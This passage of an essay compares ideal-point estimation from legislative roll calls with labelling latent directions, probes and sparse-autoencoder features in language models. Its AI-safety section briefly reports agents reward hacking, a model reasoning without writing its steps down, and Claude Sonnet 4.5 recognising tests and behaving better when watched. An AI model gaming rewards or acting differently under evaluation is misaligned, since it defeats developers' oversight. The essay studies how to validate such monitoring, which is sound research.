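# Validating the label on a latent direction: lessons from ideal-point models of voting

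## What are ideal points and latent directions, and what does a label on one claim?

An ideal point is the position that a statistical model of voting assigns to a legislator on one or more unobserved dimensions. Political scientists estimate ideal points from roll calls, the recorded yea and nay votes of a legislature. In the United States Congress, they usually interpret the main dimension as a scale from liberal to conservative. Similarly, a latent direction is a vector in the space of a language model's internal activity along which some property, such as the truth of a statement, seems to vary.

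With both ideal points and latent directions, a person chooses the label for the numbers that a calculation produces. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether "ideology" is the right label for the scores they estimate from votes, since party loyalty could produce much the same scores. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, now face the same question when they label directions with words such as "truth" and "deception", and they have far less practice at answering it.

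### From a table of votes to positions on a line

Studies of voting start from a roll-call matrix, which has one row per legislator and one column per vote. The names and votes in this small example are fictitious.

| Legislator | Vote 1 | Vote 2 | Vote 3 | Vote 4 | Vote 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yea | Yea | Nay | Yea | Yea |
| Baker | Nay | Yea | Nay | Yea | Nay |
| Cole | Nay | Nay | Nay | Yea | Yea |
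| Diaz | Nay | Nay | Yea | Yea | Nay |
| Evans | Nay | Nay | Yea | Nay | Nay |

The first four votes fit a single line. Each vote splits the list at one point, with everyone above it voting one way and everyone below it voting the other. (It doesn't matter that the yeas are at the bottom on Vote 3.) Together, the four splits determine the order from Adams to Evans, or its reverse, and we can find it without knowing what the votes were about. Vote 5 doesn't fit this order, because Cole votes with Adams and Baker does not. The best ordering therefore fits 24 of the 25 entries.

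Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, the political scientists who built the NOMINATE family of scaling methods, began with this kind of sorting. In *NOMINATE*, a short history of their work, Poole describes an early program called Edith that looked for the ordering with the fewest misplaced votes. Five legislators have 60 distinct orderings, but fifty have about 1.5 × 10⁶⁴, so Edith used a sensible search instead of checking every ordering.

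Edith also treated every misplaced vote alike. Rosenthal objected that the liberal senator Ted Kennedy voting with the conservative Jesse Helms looks like a bigger error than the moderate John Heinz voting against other moderates. He and Poole therefore moved to a probability model, NOMINATE, in which a vote against one's own side is common near the cut and rare far from it. This changed some legislators' estimated positions. Edith ranked Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat with strongly pro-labour views who voted with Republicans against abortion, as the third most liberal of 438 members of the 105th House. NOMINATE put him on the centre-left, at −0.35 on a scale from −1 to +1. Poole prefers the NOMINATE estimate but grants that no single position suits Kucinich well.

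The errors also make it possible to estimate the distances between legislators, as well as their order. In a chamber with no errors, an analyst could move Baker closer to Adams or further away and predict exactly the same votes. For this reason, Poole, Lewis and colleagues warn in *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, the guide to one version of the software, that the method handles perfect voting badly.

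Votes in real chambers contain plenty of both error and structure. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal, in *X-Politics*, computed how often each pair of senators voted on opposite sides in 1967 and 1968. Alabama's two Democrats, Sparkman and Hill, disagreed on 10 per cent of the roll calls. Hill disagreed with Fannin, an Arizona Republican, on 30 per cent, and with the announced positions of President Johnson, the leader of Hill's own party, on 49 per cent. The calculation doesn't use party membership, and a map drawn from these figures places Hill nearer to Fannin than to Johnson.

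### The voting model

The model that most later work shares takes only a few lines to derive. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, start from a legislator with ideal point x who must choose between two outcomes: a yea outcome at position p and a nay outcome at position q. The legislator likes an outcome less the further it lies from x, and the loss grows with the square of the distance. Each utility also has a random part, for everything the model leaves out:

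U(yea) = −(x − p)² + e₁

U(nay) = −(x − q)² + e₂

The legislator votes yea when U(yea) is the larger. That happens when e₂ − e₁ is smaller than (x − q)² − (x − p)². Multiplying out the squares, the x² terms cancel, and what remains is 2(p − q)x − (p² − q²), a straight line in x. Let σ be the standard deviation of e₂ − e₁ and divide through by it. The result is

P(yea) = F(bx − a), with b = 2(p − q)/σ and a = (p² − q²)/σ.

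F is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. It is the normal distribution function if the errors are normal and the logistic function if they follow the extreme-value distribution. The sign of b shows which end of the scale votes yea, and its size shows how sharply the vote divides the members. The quantity a sets the threshold. A legislator at a/b, the midpoint between p and q, has an even chance of voting either way. With several dimensions, x and b become vectors and bx becomes the dot product b·x.

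Suppose a bill would move policy from 0.2 to −0.8, and σ is 1. Then b is −2, a is 0.6 and the midpoint is −0.3. A legislator at −1 votes yea with probability 0.92, one at −0.3 with probability 0.5, and one at +1 with probability of about 0.005.

Psychologists already had the same formula, known in educational testing as the two-parameter item-response model. There, x is a pupil's ability, b is how well a question separates strong pupils from weak ones, and a is the question's difficulty. Testers are mostly interested in the questions, while researchers who study Congress are mostly interested in x.

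Nobody observes x, b or a. Regression would give analysts b and a for every vote if they knew the ideal points, and the ideal points if they knew b and a. The algorithm of Clinton and colleagues starts from arbitrary values and alternates between these two regressions thousands of times. For the 105th Senate, with 100 members and 534 votes that were not unanimous, even a one-dimensional model has 1,168 unknowns. Many sets of axes fit the votes equally well, so the analyst must also choose the origin, the scale and which end is positive. The one-dimensional model correctly classified 89.9 per cent of 444,326 individual votes in the 106th House.

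NOMINATE replaces the negative square with a bell-shaped utility function, β·exp(−½w²d²), where d is the distance to the outcome, w is a weight, and β sets how much distance matters relative to chance. *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the difference with a legislator who wants no new F-22 fighter jets but has to choose between 1,000 and 998. Under the bell curve the two options are almost equally bad, so the vote is close to a coin flip, whereas under the quadratic function the gap between them is enormous, larger than the gap between 60 and 58. When Carroll and colleagues estimated a mixture of the two shapes from voting data, members' utility functions were very nearly bell-shaped through almost all of Congress's history. The choice of shape affects how one pictures a legislator deciding, but it has relatively little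 effect on the ideal points.

### Directions inside a language model

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state h, a vector of typically thousands of numbers, also called activations, that the following layers take as input. Anyone who runs the model can observe h in full, unlike an ideal point, but the numbers are hard to interpret.

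The simplest way to get a direction is to collect two sets of texts, say true statements and false ones, average the hidden states of each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a mean-difference direction. For example, if hidden states had only two coordinates, and true statements averaged (2.0, 1.0) and false ones (0.0, 0.5), subtracting the false average from the true one would give the direction (2.0, 0.5). A new text with h = (1.5, 1.0) would score 1.5 × 2.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 3.5. The point halfway between the two averages scores about 2.4, so the new text falls on the "true" side.

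A probe starts from the same two sets but fits the weights by regression. It is usually linear, with a score of w·h and a probability F(w·h − c) that the text has the property, where c is a threshold. This has the same form as the voting formula, but the voting analyst has to infer x, while the probing researcher measures h directly and already knows which texts are true. Because regression chooses w to minimise prediction error, a probe can give little weight to a noisy coordinate on which the averages differ, or use one coordinate to cancel noise in another. A probe and a mean difference can therefore point in different directions even when both are computed from the same texts.

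Researchers can also use a direction to steer a model. They add a multiple of a vector v to the hidden state h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, and watch how the output changes. They may instead subtract the multiple or delete the part of h that lies along v.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without needing sets of true and false texts. It is a small auxiliary network that converts h into a long list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and then approximates h as c + Dz. Its training penalises the squared gap between h and this approximation, as well as activity in z. Each column of D is a direction, which researchers call a feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, point out that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity rather than the recovery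 of any particular concept. One concept may be spread over several features, or a narrow feature may take over part of a broader one. An inactive "French" feature is therefore poor evidence that the model has no information about French at that moment.

### Labels that come first and labels that come last

These methods differ in when the word arrives.

| Method | What the analyst supplies | When the label arrives |
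|---|---|---|
| Probe | Texts sorted by the property | Before fitting |
| Mean difference | Two sets of texts | Before averaging |
| Principal components (the directions of greatest variation) | Unsorted activations | After inspection |
| SAE features | Unsorted activations | After inspection |
| Voting dimensions | Unsorted votes | After inspection |

Steering is missing from the table because it takes a direction, and its label, from one of the other methods.

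A label that comes first can still mislead. The direction is guaranteed to separate the two sets of texts, but the label only describes how they were sorted, and the sets may differ in other ways. In the example with two coordinates, suppose the second coordinate rises with sentence length and the true statements happened to be a little longer. Length is then part of the "truth" direction, and this can't be detected from the arithmetic.

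A label chosen after the scores are estimated has a different weakness. Someone looks at the legislators or texts with the highest scores and picks a word that covers them. In Congress, that person usually knows the members well. For SAE features, Lamsiyah and colleagues class a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. They want the description to predict which unseen texts will activate the feature, with tests that include near misses a wrong description would wrongly cover.

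None of this shows which method is more useful. One benchmark reported in the survey tested how well each method could make a model answer in a chosen language. Mean differences on the raw activations scored 84.5, and the SAE version scored 42.3. The two settings used different layers, so the gap may not be due to the SAE.

### Three claims in one word

Whoever writes "ideology" beside a voting dimension, or "deception" beside a direction, makes several claims at once, and they need different evidence.

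The easiest claim to check is that the score predicts something, though the raw percentage of correct predictions can overstate how well it does so. On the Open Housing Act of 1968, which passed the Senate by 71 votes to 20, the two-dimensional model of McCarty and colleagues misclassified three senators. That makes it 97 per cent correct, but guessing "yea" for everybody would have been 78 per cent correct. They therefore report the share of that guess's 20 errors that the model eliminates, which is (20 − 3)/20, or 0.85. A probe's accuracy needs the same correction when one class is much more common than the other in the test texts.

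The second claim is that the score measures the construct named in the label, a concept that nobody can observe directly. Prediction does not establish this. A score that recorded only party membership would predict most votes in a polarised Congress but would be a bad measure of how conservative a member is. Readers can easily miss the step from prediction to measurement. Luque and Sosa (2022), in *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies*, write that ideal points close together are evidence of similar voting records, which is nearly true by construction. They then say this closeness indicates latent traits, such as ideological preferences, that underlie the voting. That is a much larger claim, and it includes a third one.

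The third claim is that the legislator, or the model, acts on the construct. In the voting model this is an assumption. The derivation above begins with legislators who compare two outcomes and sincerely choose the one they prefer, so a good fit cannot show that they vote this way. Clinton and colleagues say that analysts should generally not use ideal points estimated by assuming sincere voting to test theories of vote trading or party discipline. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their utility functions have an "as if" quality. A reader can treat the voting model as a summary of how often members at each position vote each way, without accepting its account of their motives.

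The second and third claims differ just as much for language models, because a hidden state can carry information that later layers do not use. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature may predict a text's sentiment, be useful for steering it, or be part of how the model determines sentiment, and that each of these needs its own test. Interpretability researchers do have one advantage over political scientists, since they can change a feature directly, which is impossible with a senator's conservatism.

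*Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) conflates these claims in its title. It concerns agents that earn a high score by cheating the scoring system. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, summarises its finding as an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, together with probes that detect it. That summary describes prediction, which may be all anyone needs to catch cheats. The word "know" adds a claim about what the signal means to the model, and a good detection rate would not show whether that claim is true.

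### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem before either field did. They can check a typing test against how well people type, but they can't check an anxiety test this way because no single observable thing counts as anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that the meaning of a construct like anxiety lies in its expected relations: what should raise it, what it should lead to, and which other traits should or should not go with it. Validating the test means checking those relations one by one.

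Two points from their account also apply to labels on latent directions. First, no single coefficient can, in general, express construct validity, so a correlation of 0.9 with another measure is not enough to validate a label. Second, when an expected relation fails to appear, the fault may lie with the test, the theory behind the construct, or the design of the study. If a "deception" score stays flat while a model deceives someone, the score may be bad, or deception may not be a single thing inside the model.

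Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, also psychologists, named two parts of this work in 1959. One is convergent validity, the agreement between a score and independent measures of the same construct. If ideal points measure ideology, they should agree with the policy views the same politicians report in a confidential survey.

Discriminant validity is evidence that a score differs from measures of other constructs, especially those most easily confused with the one it is meant to measure. If ideal points measure ideology, they should separate the more conservative members of a party from the less conservative ones, which a measure of party membership cannot do.

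A score can do well on the first and fail the second. In a polarised chamber, almost everything political correlates with almost everything else, so agreement is weak evidence and most of the information is in the differences.

### What rides on the label in AI safety

Labelled directions are attractive for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, because the usual way of monitoring a model is getting worse. Developers mostly read the model's output and its written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on 3 December for the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. The more a model can do that, the less developers can learn from its written reasoning and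 the more they have to rely on its activations.

Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitoring, which inspects activations directly, because reading what a model writes may come to catch fewer problems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one tool for reading activations. One copy of a language model labels an activation with a paragraph describing it, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward a faithful description, so the researchers checked their case studies by independent methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day before Lindsey's update, cautions that many monitoring techniques across the field are new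 and that their limits are poorly understood.

A wrong label can mislead even when steering with the vector changes the model's behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Neel Nanda and colleagues, recounts how Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. The model had also become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector labelled "evaluation awareness", the rate rose to about 8 per cent. These two rates alone don't show whether the label is right. If it is, 8 per cent is the better estimate of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. If the vector also carried some general carefulness, subtracting it made the model more reckless than usual, and 8 per cent is too high.

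## Why can the data not say which axes are the real ones?

The label on an axis can be no better justified than the choice of that axis. In a voting model with two or more dimensions, the votes alone cannot justify that choice, because an analyst can rotate, stretch, skew or shift the axes without changing the model's prediction for any vote.

### The proof

A legislator at x votes yea with probability F(b·x − a). With d dimensions, take any invertible d × d matrix A and any vector c, and move every legislator to

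x* = Ax + c.

Then change the numbers for every vote to

b* = (A⁻¹)ᵀb and a* = a + b·A⁻¹c.

The new product is b*·x* = b·A⁻¹(Ax + c) = b·x + b·A⁻¹c. Subtracting a* leaves b·x − a, the original expression. Each legislator's chance of voting yea on each bill is therefore the same under both sets of positions, so no table of votes can be evidence for one set over the other.

More votes would not determine A and c, even if a senate went on voting forever. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) explains that identification concerns what a researcher could infer from perfect knowledge of the distribution behind the data, which no sample provides.

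The matrix A has d² entries and c has d, so the analyst has to add d(d+1) restrictions, which is two in one dimension, six in two dimensions and twelve in three. Clinton and colleagues take the conditions from a 2003 proof by Rivers, who is one of them. In one dimension, setting the mean of the ideal points to 0 and their standard deviation to 1 fixes the zero point and the unit of length, but left and right can still be swapped.

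A can stretch and slant the space, even though the model is based on distances and this changes the distances between legislators, because the positions of the yea and nay outcomes are also unobserved and can shift to compensate. Analysts usually rule out stretching and slanting by requiring the ideal points to have mean zero, a variance of one on every axis and no correlation between axes. In two dimensions, this supplies five of the six restrictions needed, and the sixth would set the angle of the axes. *ℓ₀-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) proves a similar result for a model that allows some legislators and roll calls to depart from the general pattern. Under the theorem's conditions, the votes determine the ideal points up to a rotation, a reflection or both.

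### Four legislators, two charts

Suppose four legislators sit at the corners of a square. The first coordinate is how conservative they are on economic policy, and the second is how conservative they are on social policy. They vote on a tax cut, with b = (2, 0), and on an abortion ban, with b = (0, 2). For both votes, a = 0.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2. The same formula changes the tax cut's b to (1.41, −1.41) and the abortion ban's to (1.41, 1.41).

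| Legislator | Old position | New position | b·x, tax cut | b·x, abortion ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Grant | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | 2 | −2 |
| Hayes | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | −2 | 2 |
| Irwin | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) | −2 | −2 |

The last two columns are the same for both sets of positions. For Grant and the tax cut, the old chart gives 1 × 2 + (−1) × 0 = 2 and the new one gives 0 × 1.41 + (−1.41) × (−1.41) = 2. With normal errors, Grant votes for the tax cut with probability 0.98 on both charts.

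The natural names for the axes are different, though. On the new chart, the horizontal axis runs from Irwin, who is liberal on everything, to Flynn, who is conservative on everything, and most people would call it "left–right". The vertical axis runs from Grant, who wants low taxes and legal abortion, to Hayes, who wants neither, and could be called "libertarian–populist".

Some statements about the legislators change as well. Grant scores zero on "left–right" and so looks like a moderate, but on the old chart Grant is at the end of both scales. Rotation doesn't change distances, so Flynn is 2 units from Grant and 2.83 from Irwin on both charts. The claim that Flynn votes more like Grant than like Irwin is therefore better supported than the claim that Grant is a moderate.

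### Fixing the axes by hand

The simplest remedy is to fix the positions of d + 1 legislators, where d is the number of dimensions. In one dimension, Clinton and colleagues suggest putting Ted Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at +1. In two dimensions, the analyst has to fix three legislators who don't lie on a line, which means choosing six coordinates. Luque and Sosa call them anchor legislators and recommend choosing people with well-known and distinctive politics. This assumes that the analyst already knows what the axes are. The analyst can fix Flynn, Grant and Hayes at either their old or their new positions, and will get back whichever chart those positions came from.

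An analyst can also fix votes. *Assessing differences in legislators' revealed preferences* (2016) describes a common rule, under which the first chosen vote may depend only on the first axis, the second only on the first two, and so on. This sets d(d−1)/2 coefficients to zero, exactly the number of angles that remain open after the analyst has fixed the means, variances and correlations. In two dimensions it is a single zero, so one vote decides where both axes go. (Requiring certain coefficients to be positive takes care of reflections.)

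In *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, Jackman (2001) found that a single dimension clearly separated senators on 446 of the 486 roll calls he used from the 105th Senate (1997 and 1998). When he tried to add a second dimension with vague starting assumptions, he couldn't get a clear answer. He then looked through the 40 roll calls that the first dimension didn't explain and noticed that five came from the same day, 30 April 1998. Four of those were about expanding NATO to Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic.

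Jackman chose two of the four votes: one on a proposal to wait until the three countries had joined the European Union, and one on final passage. He set prior distributions that held both votes' coefficients on the first axis very close to zero and centred those on the second at −4 and +4. In the fitted model, 38 votes depended on the second axis alone. Many concerned trade, but others concerned tobacco subsidies, a tax exemption for ethanol and senators' own pay. He described the axis as something like "free-trade/internationalist" but said this label did not cover everything in it.

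Jackman thinks the data supplied most of that content, since he put informative priors on only 4 of 972 coefficients. That is a fair account of which other votes line up with the NATO votes. But the votes left only the angle of the axes undetermined, and one informative prior is enough to choose it. He reports that using either NATO vote alone gives almost the same result, which suggests that the choice between those two votes matters little, but doesn't show whether the choice of subject matters. Using two farm-subsidy votes instead would be a harder test. Adding the axis also improved the fit only slightly, raising the share of correctly classified votes from 87.78 to 88.62 per cent.

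Jackman counts eight equivalent solutions in two dimensions, because each axis can point either way and the two can swap places, but there are infinitely many. His vague priors treat all directions alike, so the axes can be rotated by any angle without worsening the fit. More Senate votes would therefore not have ruled out the smeared results he got before fixing the NATO votes.

### NOMINATE's conventions

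*Measuring Bias and Uncertainty in Ideal Point Estimates via the Parametric Bootstrap* (Lewis and Poole, 2003) describes how W-NOMINATE handles the same problem. The program first fits one dimension, placing the most extreme legislators at −1 and +1. It then adds a second dimension to improve on the first, while keeping all legislators inside a circle of radius one. The first axis is therefore roughly the single line that best predicts the votes, and the second accounts for voting patterns the first does not explain. For Congress between the late 1930s and the 1980s, the second axis mainly captured the split between northern and southern Democrats over civil rights.

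This convention is sensible and saves anyone from having to choose anchors, but it assumes that the line that predicts best is also the one worth naming. In the square above, the four legislators are equally spread out in every direction, so which line predicts best depends on which bills come to a vote.

Small standard errors don't show which axes are the real ones. To estimate standard errors for the 90th Senate, Lewis and Poole used the fitted model to simulate 1,000 new tables of votes and estimated the senators' positions from each. They then rotated each set of positions to match the original as closely as possible, a step called Procrustes alignment. Without it, arbitrary rotations would have counted as error. The standard errors were 0.09 or less on the first dimension for 97 of the 101 senators, and 0.10 or less on the second for 90 of the 101. The arrangement of the senators is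 therefore stable, but these figures don't include uncertainty about the angle of the axes, because the alignment removed it.

The conventions also make it hard to check one program against another. Lewis and Poole compared NOMINATE with the Bayesian method of Clinton and colleagues in only one dimension, and they note that the two methods' restrictions differ too much for an easy comparison in more dimensions.

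Votes can be evidence for one set of axes over another if the model measures distance differently. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) discusses a proposal by Shin, Lim and Park in which legislators judge outcomes by Manhattan distance, the sum of the gaps along each axis. By this measure, Flynn is 2 units from Grant and 4 from Irwin on the old chart, but 2.83 from each on the new one. The two charts therefore make different predictions about votes.

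Using Manhattan distance to identify the axes assumes that legislators add up their disagreements issue by issue. If they don't, the model will still produce a set of axes, but they may be the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues find Manhattan distance awkward to interpret on a map and use straight-line distance in their own model, which brings back the rotation problem. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* states the general rule that identification is always relative to a model and never comes from data alone.

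### Letting the shape of the data decide

Statisticians have two well-known ways to choose a rotation without naming any legislator or vote in advance. Varimax, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser published in 1958, chooses the axes that maximise the variance of the squared coefficients on each axis, summed over the axes. The aim is to give each vote one large coefficient and otherwise small ones. The squared coefficients of the two votes are (4, 0) and (0, 4) on the old chart and all 2 on the new one, so varimax chooses the old axes, "economic policy" and "social policy".

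Now suppose party leaders never allow separate votes on taxes and abortion. One bill combines the tax cut with the abortion ban, and another combines the tax cut with abortion rights. These bills have b = (1.41, 1.41) and b = (1.41, −1.41) on the old chart, but each depends on only one axis of the new chart. Varimax now returns the axes "left–right" and "libertarian–populist", even though the legislators' views are the same as before and only the bundling of the bills has changed.

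Independent component analysis instead uses the legislators' positions to find axes on which knowing one coordinate gives no information about the other. On the old chart, each of the four combinations of economic and social views occurs once, so the coordinates are independent. On the new chart they are dependent. For example, if you know that Flynn scores 1.41 on the first axis, you can work out that Flynn scores 0 on the second. The method therefore selects the old axes, regardless of how the leaders bundle their bills.

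But if the analyst wants each legislator to be far from zero on as few axes as possible, the new chart is better, because each legislator scores zero on one of its axes. Independence and sparsity are both reasonable criteria, but they favor different charts of the same four people.

Independent component analysis also requires that positions follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution on at most one axis. A round Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle, so it gives no clue about the axes. The usual Bayesian prior for ideal points is such a cloud, and it makes no use of any non-Gaussian shape in the positions. In a polarised chamber, the independence assumption is a bigger worry, since members who are conservative on taxes tend to be conservative on abortion too.

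### Changing the basis inside a network

If we replace every hidden state h in a network with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, a matching probe gives every text the same score as before. Training labels help fix a probe's direction, as anchor legislators help fix the axes of an ideal-point model, but they constrain it less when h has more coordinates than there are texts. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 texts, infinitely many weight vectors will usually separate the two classes perfectly, and the researcher's penalty on large weights determines which one is chosen.

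Principal components and SAE features have no labels to fix their axes. Principal components are usually unique because the method requires uncorrelated axes in order of variance, but there is no general reason for a concept to lie along the direction in which activations vary most. An SAE approximates h as c + Dz, and Dz equals (DR⁻¹)(Rz) for any invertible matrix R, so we cannot choose between D and DR⁻¹ from reconstruction alone. The choice has to come from the requirement that z be mostly zeros, which makes sparsity the SAE's identification constraint.

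Probes and steering vectors also transform differently when the basis changes. If h becomes Ah, a probe w has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep its score w·h the same. We add a steering vector v to h, so v has to become Av. Suppose w and v are both (1, 1), and A leaves the first coordinate alone and multiplies the second by 10. The probe becomes (1, 0.1) and the steering vector becomes (1, 10). Both still do what they did before, but the cosine between them has fallen from 1 to about 0.2.

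A mean-difference direction is a difference between hidden states, so it transforms like a steering vector when the coordinates change. Using it as a probe, by taking its dot product with the hidden state h, gives scores that depend on the units of the coordinates. Multiplying the direction by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix removes this dependence, because the result transforms like a probe.

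Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do not allow every A. Many of them use root-mean-square normalisation. Before each block, the network divides h by the square root of the average of its squared coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. If we fold the gains into the weights that come next, the normalisation only divides h by a number proportional to its length. A rotation preserves length, so we can rotate everything the blocks write into the hidden state, undo the rotation wherever they read from it, and get a network with exactly the same outputs. An uneven stretch changes the lengths of different hidden states by different factors, and the surrounding weights can't correct for that exactly.

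Apart from a uniform change of scale, then, the exact symmetry of the main hidden state covers only rotations and reflections. These preserve angles, and for a rotation (A⁻¹)ᵀ equals A, so probes and steering vectors turn together. Such changes can't produce the drop from 1 to 0.2 in the example, and a cosine between two directions in the same layer of one model is a definite fact about that model. Comparing raw coordinates between separately trained models requires aligning them first. The symmetry is narrower inside the feed-forward layers because the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. Rotating those coordinates generally changes the output, so individual neurons there do have a special status.

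### The causal inner product

A cosine can be well defined and still be a poor guide to how concepts relate. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch address this problem in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). A language model computes a final vector λ and takes its dot product with each token's vector γ. These products determine the next-token probabilities. As in the voting proof, replacing every γ by Aγ and λ by (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves the probabilities unchanged, though it can change the angles between vectors. The probabilities therefore can't determine which angles between concepts are meaningful.

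Park and colleagues respond by deciding what a right angle should mean. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary freely without the other, as with male or female and English or French: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The researchers require an inner product that makes such concepts perpendicular. If separable concepts are also statistically independent across the vocabulary, one natural choice is

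⟨γ₁, γ₂⟩ = γ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹γ₂,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. When γ becomes Aγ, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and the A's cancel, so the value doesn't depend on the basis. The same matrix also converts one kind of direction into the other. If γ̄ is a concept's direction among the token vectors, where it works as a probe, then Σ⁻¹γ̄ is a direction for steering λ.

In tests on the model LLaMA-2, separable concepts were mostly close to perpendicular under this inner product. This alone is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. The independence assumption is also questionable, because it gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, however rare. And the method only measures angles between concepts that a researcher has already chosen, so it can't find the axes in unlabelled activations.

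### How well sparsity fixes SAE features

If sparsity fully determined the features, two SAEs trained on the same activations would find the same ones, perhaps in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Their SAEs had about 131,000 features and were trained on activations from a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared between seeds.

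Paulo and Belrose saw the same problem in several layers of three language models and with two datasets. It was worse for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients, than for ReLU SAEs, which use a penalty on the coefficients' total size. The difference remained when the two types were equally sparse. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

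The axes an SAE finds also depend on its size. Patrick Leask and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), compared small SAEs with larger ones. Some features of the larger SAEs captured information that the smaller ones had missed, while others closely resembled features the smaller ones already had. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, which decomposed a feature for "Einstein" into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Whether "Einstein" has its own axis or is a combination of three others therefore depends partly on how many features the researcher asks for.

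Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead. They trained four types of SAE on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens' worth of activations, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. To pair up features, they looked for the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. They did this twice, once for the encoder directions, which detect a feature, and once for the decoder directions, which write it back into the reconstruction. A strict match needs the same partner both times and a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. These are the results for Google's Gemma-2-2B, in per cent of features:

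| SAE type | Training tokens | Same partner both times | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2 | 28.4 |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1 | 41.1 |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3 | 47.3 |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6 | 2.2 |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2 | 16.9 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5 | 28.9 |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so an SAE can rebuild activations well while most of its features still fail the strict test. Features that pass the looser test can have very different labels. In one matched pair with medium similarity, the automatic description was about medical words, especially cancer, for the smaller run and about mathematical expressions and code for the reference. A pair with high similarity had nearly the same description in both runs, about comparative words such as those that come before "than".

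These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who changed the seed and kept the data. Ghosh and colleagues may have made agreement easier by starting their runs from the same weights. In two of their three published examples, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had differed. The study also includes a theorem that the features converge as the data grow, but the theorem assumes that all the best solutions share one set of features, which is the point in question.

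Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, starts all six SAEs in one experiment from the same weights so that a given feature number refers to the same thing in each. This is a practical way to make SAEs comparable, much like fixing anchor legislators, but neither method shows that the shared axes are the right ones. The experiment did show that some apparent disagreement between SAEs comes from measuring effects at different tokens. Researchers often measure a feature's effect at the token where it is most active, and that token was the same in any two of these SAEs for only 13.9 per cent of features on Gemma-2-2B. For the features that Noël could compare directly, disagreement between SAEs accounted for 7.6 per cent of the variance in measured effects, which fell to about zero when the same tokens were used for every SAE.

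*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest parallel to the voting problem. It estimates, for each feature, the probability that a similar one would reappear in an independently trained SAE. Reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions depended mostly on the stable features. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but they lay in low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared from seed to seed, although the axes within those subspaces differed between SAEs. In a synthetic model with known true features, SAEs could likewise recover the subspace without recovering the individual directions.

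Anyone who wants to label an SAE feature "deception" can first retrain the SAE from several seeds. If the runs recover the same subspace but different directions within it, the label can at most describe the subspace, and steering along one of those directions tests an arbitrary choice of axis. If the runs recover the same direction, the label at least refers to something stable. But every run uses the same kind of sparsity constraint, so their agreement can't show that this constraint picks out the directions the language model itself uses.

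## Can a single dimension be an artefact of two opposed groups?

An analyst has to decide how many axes to fit before considering their angle. Basing that decision on how much each extra axis improves the fit can give a badly wrong answer when the legislators, or the texts, fall into two groups that are far apart.

### How analysts count voting dimensions

The usual yardstick, the aggregate proportional reduction in error or APRE, applies the calculation for the Open Housing Act to a whole set of votes, with the size of the minority on each vote as the number of errors to beat:

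APRE = Σ(minority size − model's errors) / Σ(minority size)

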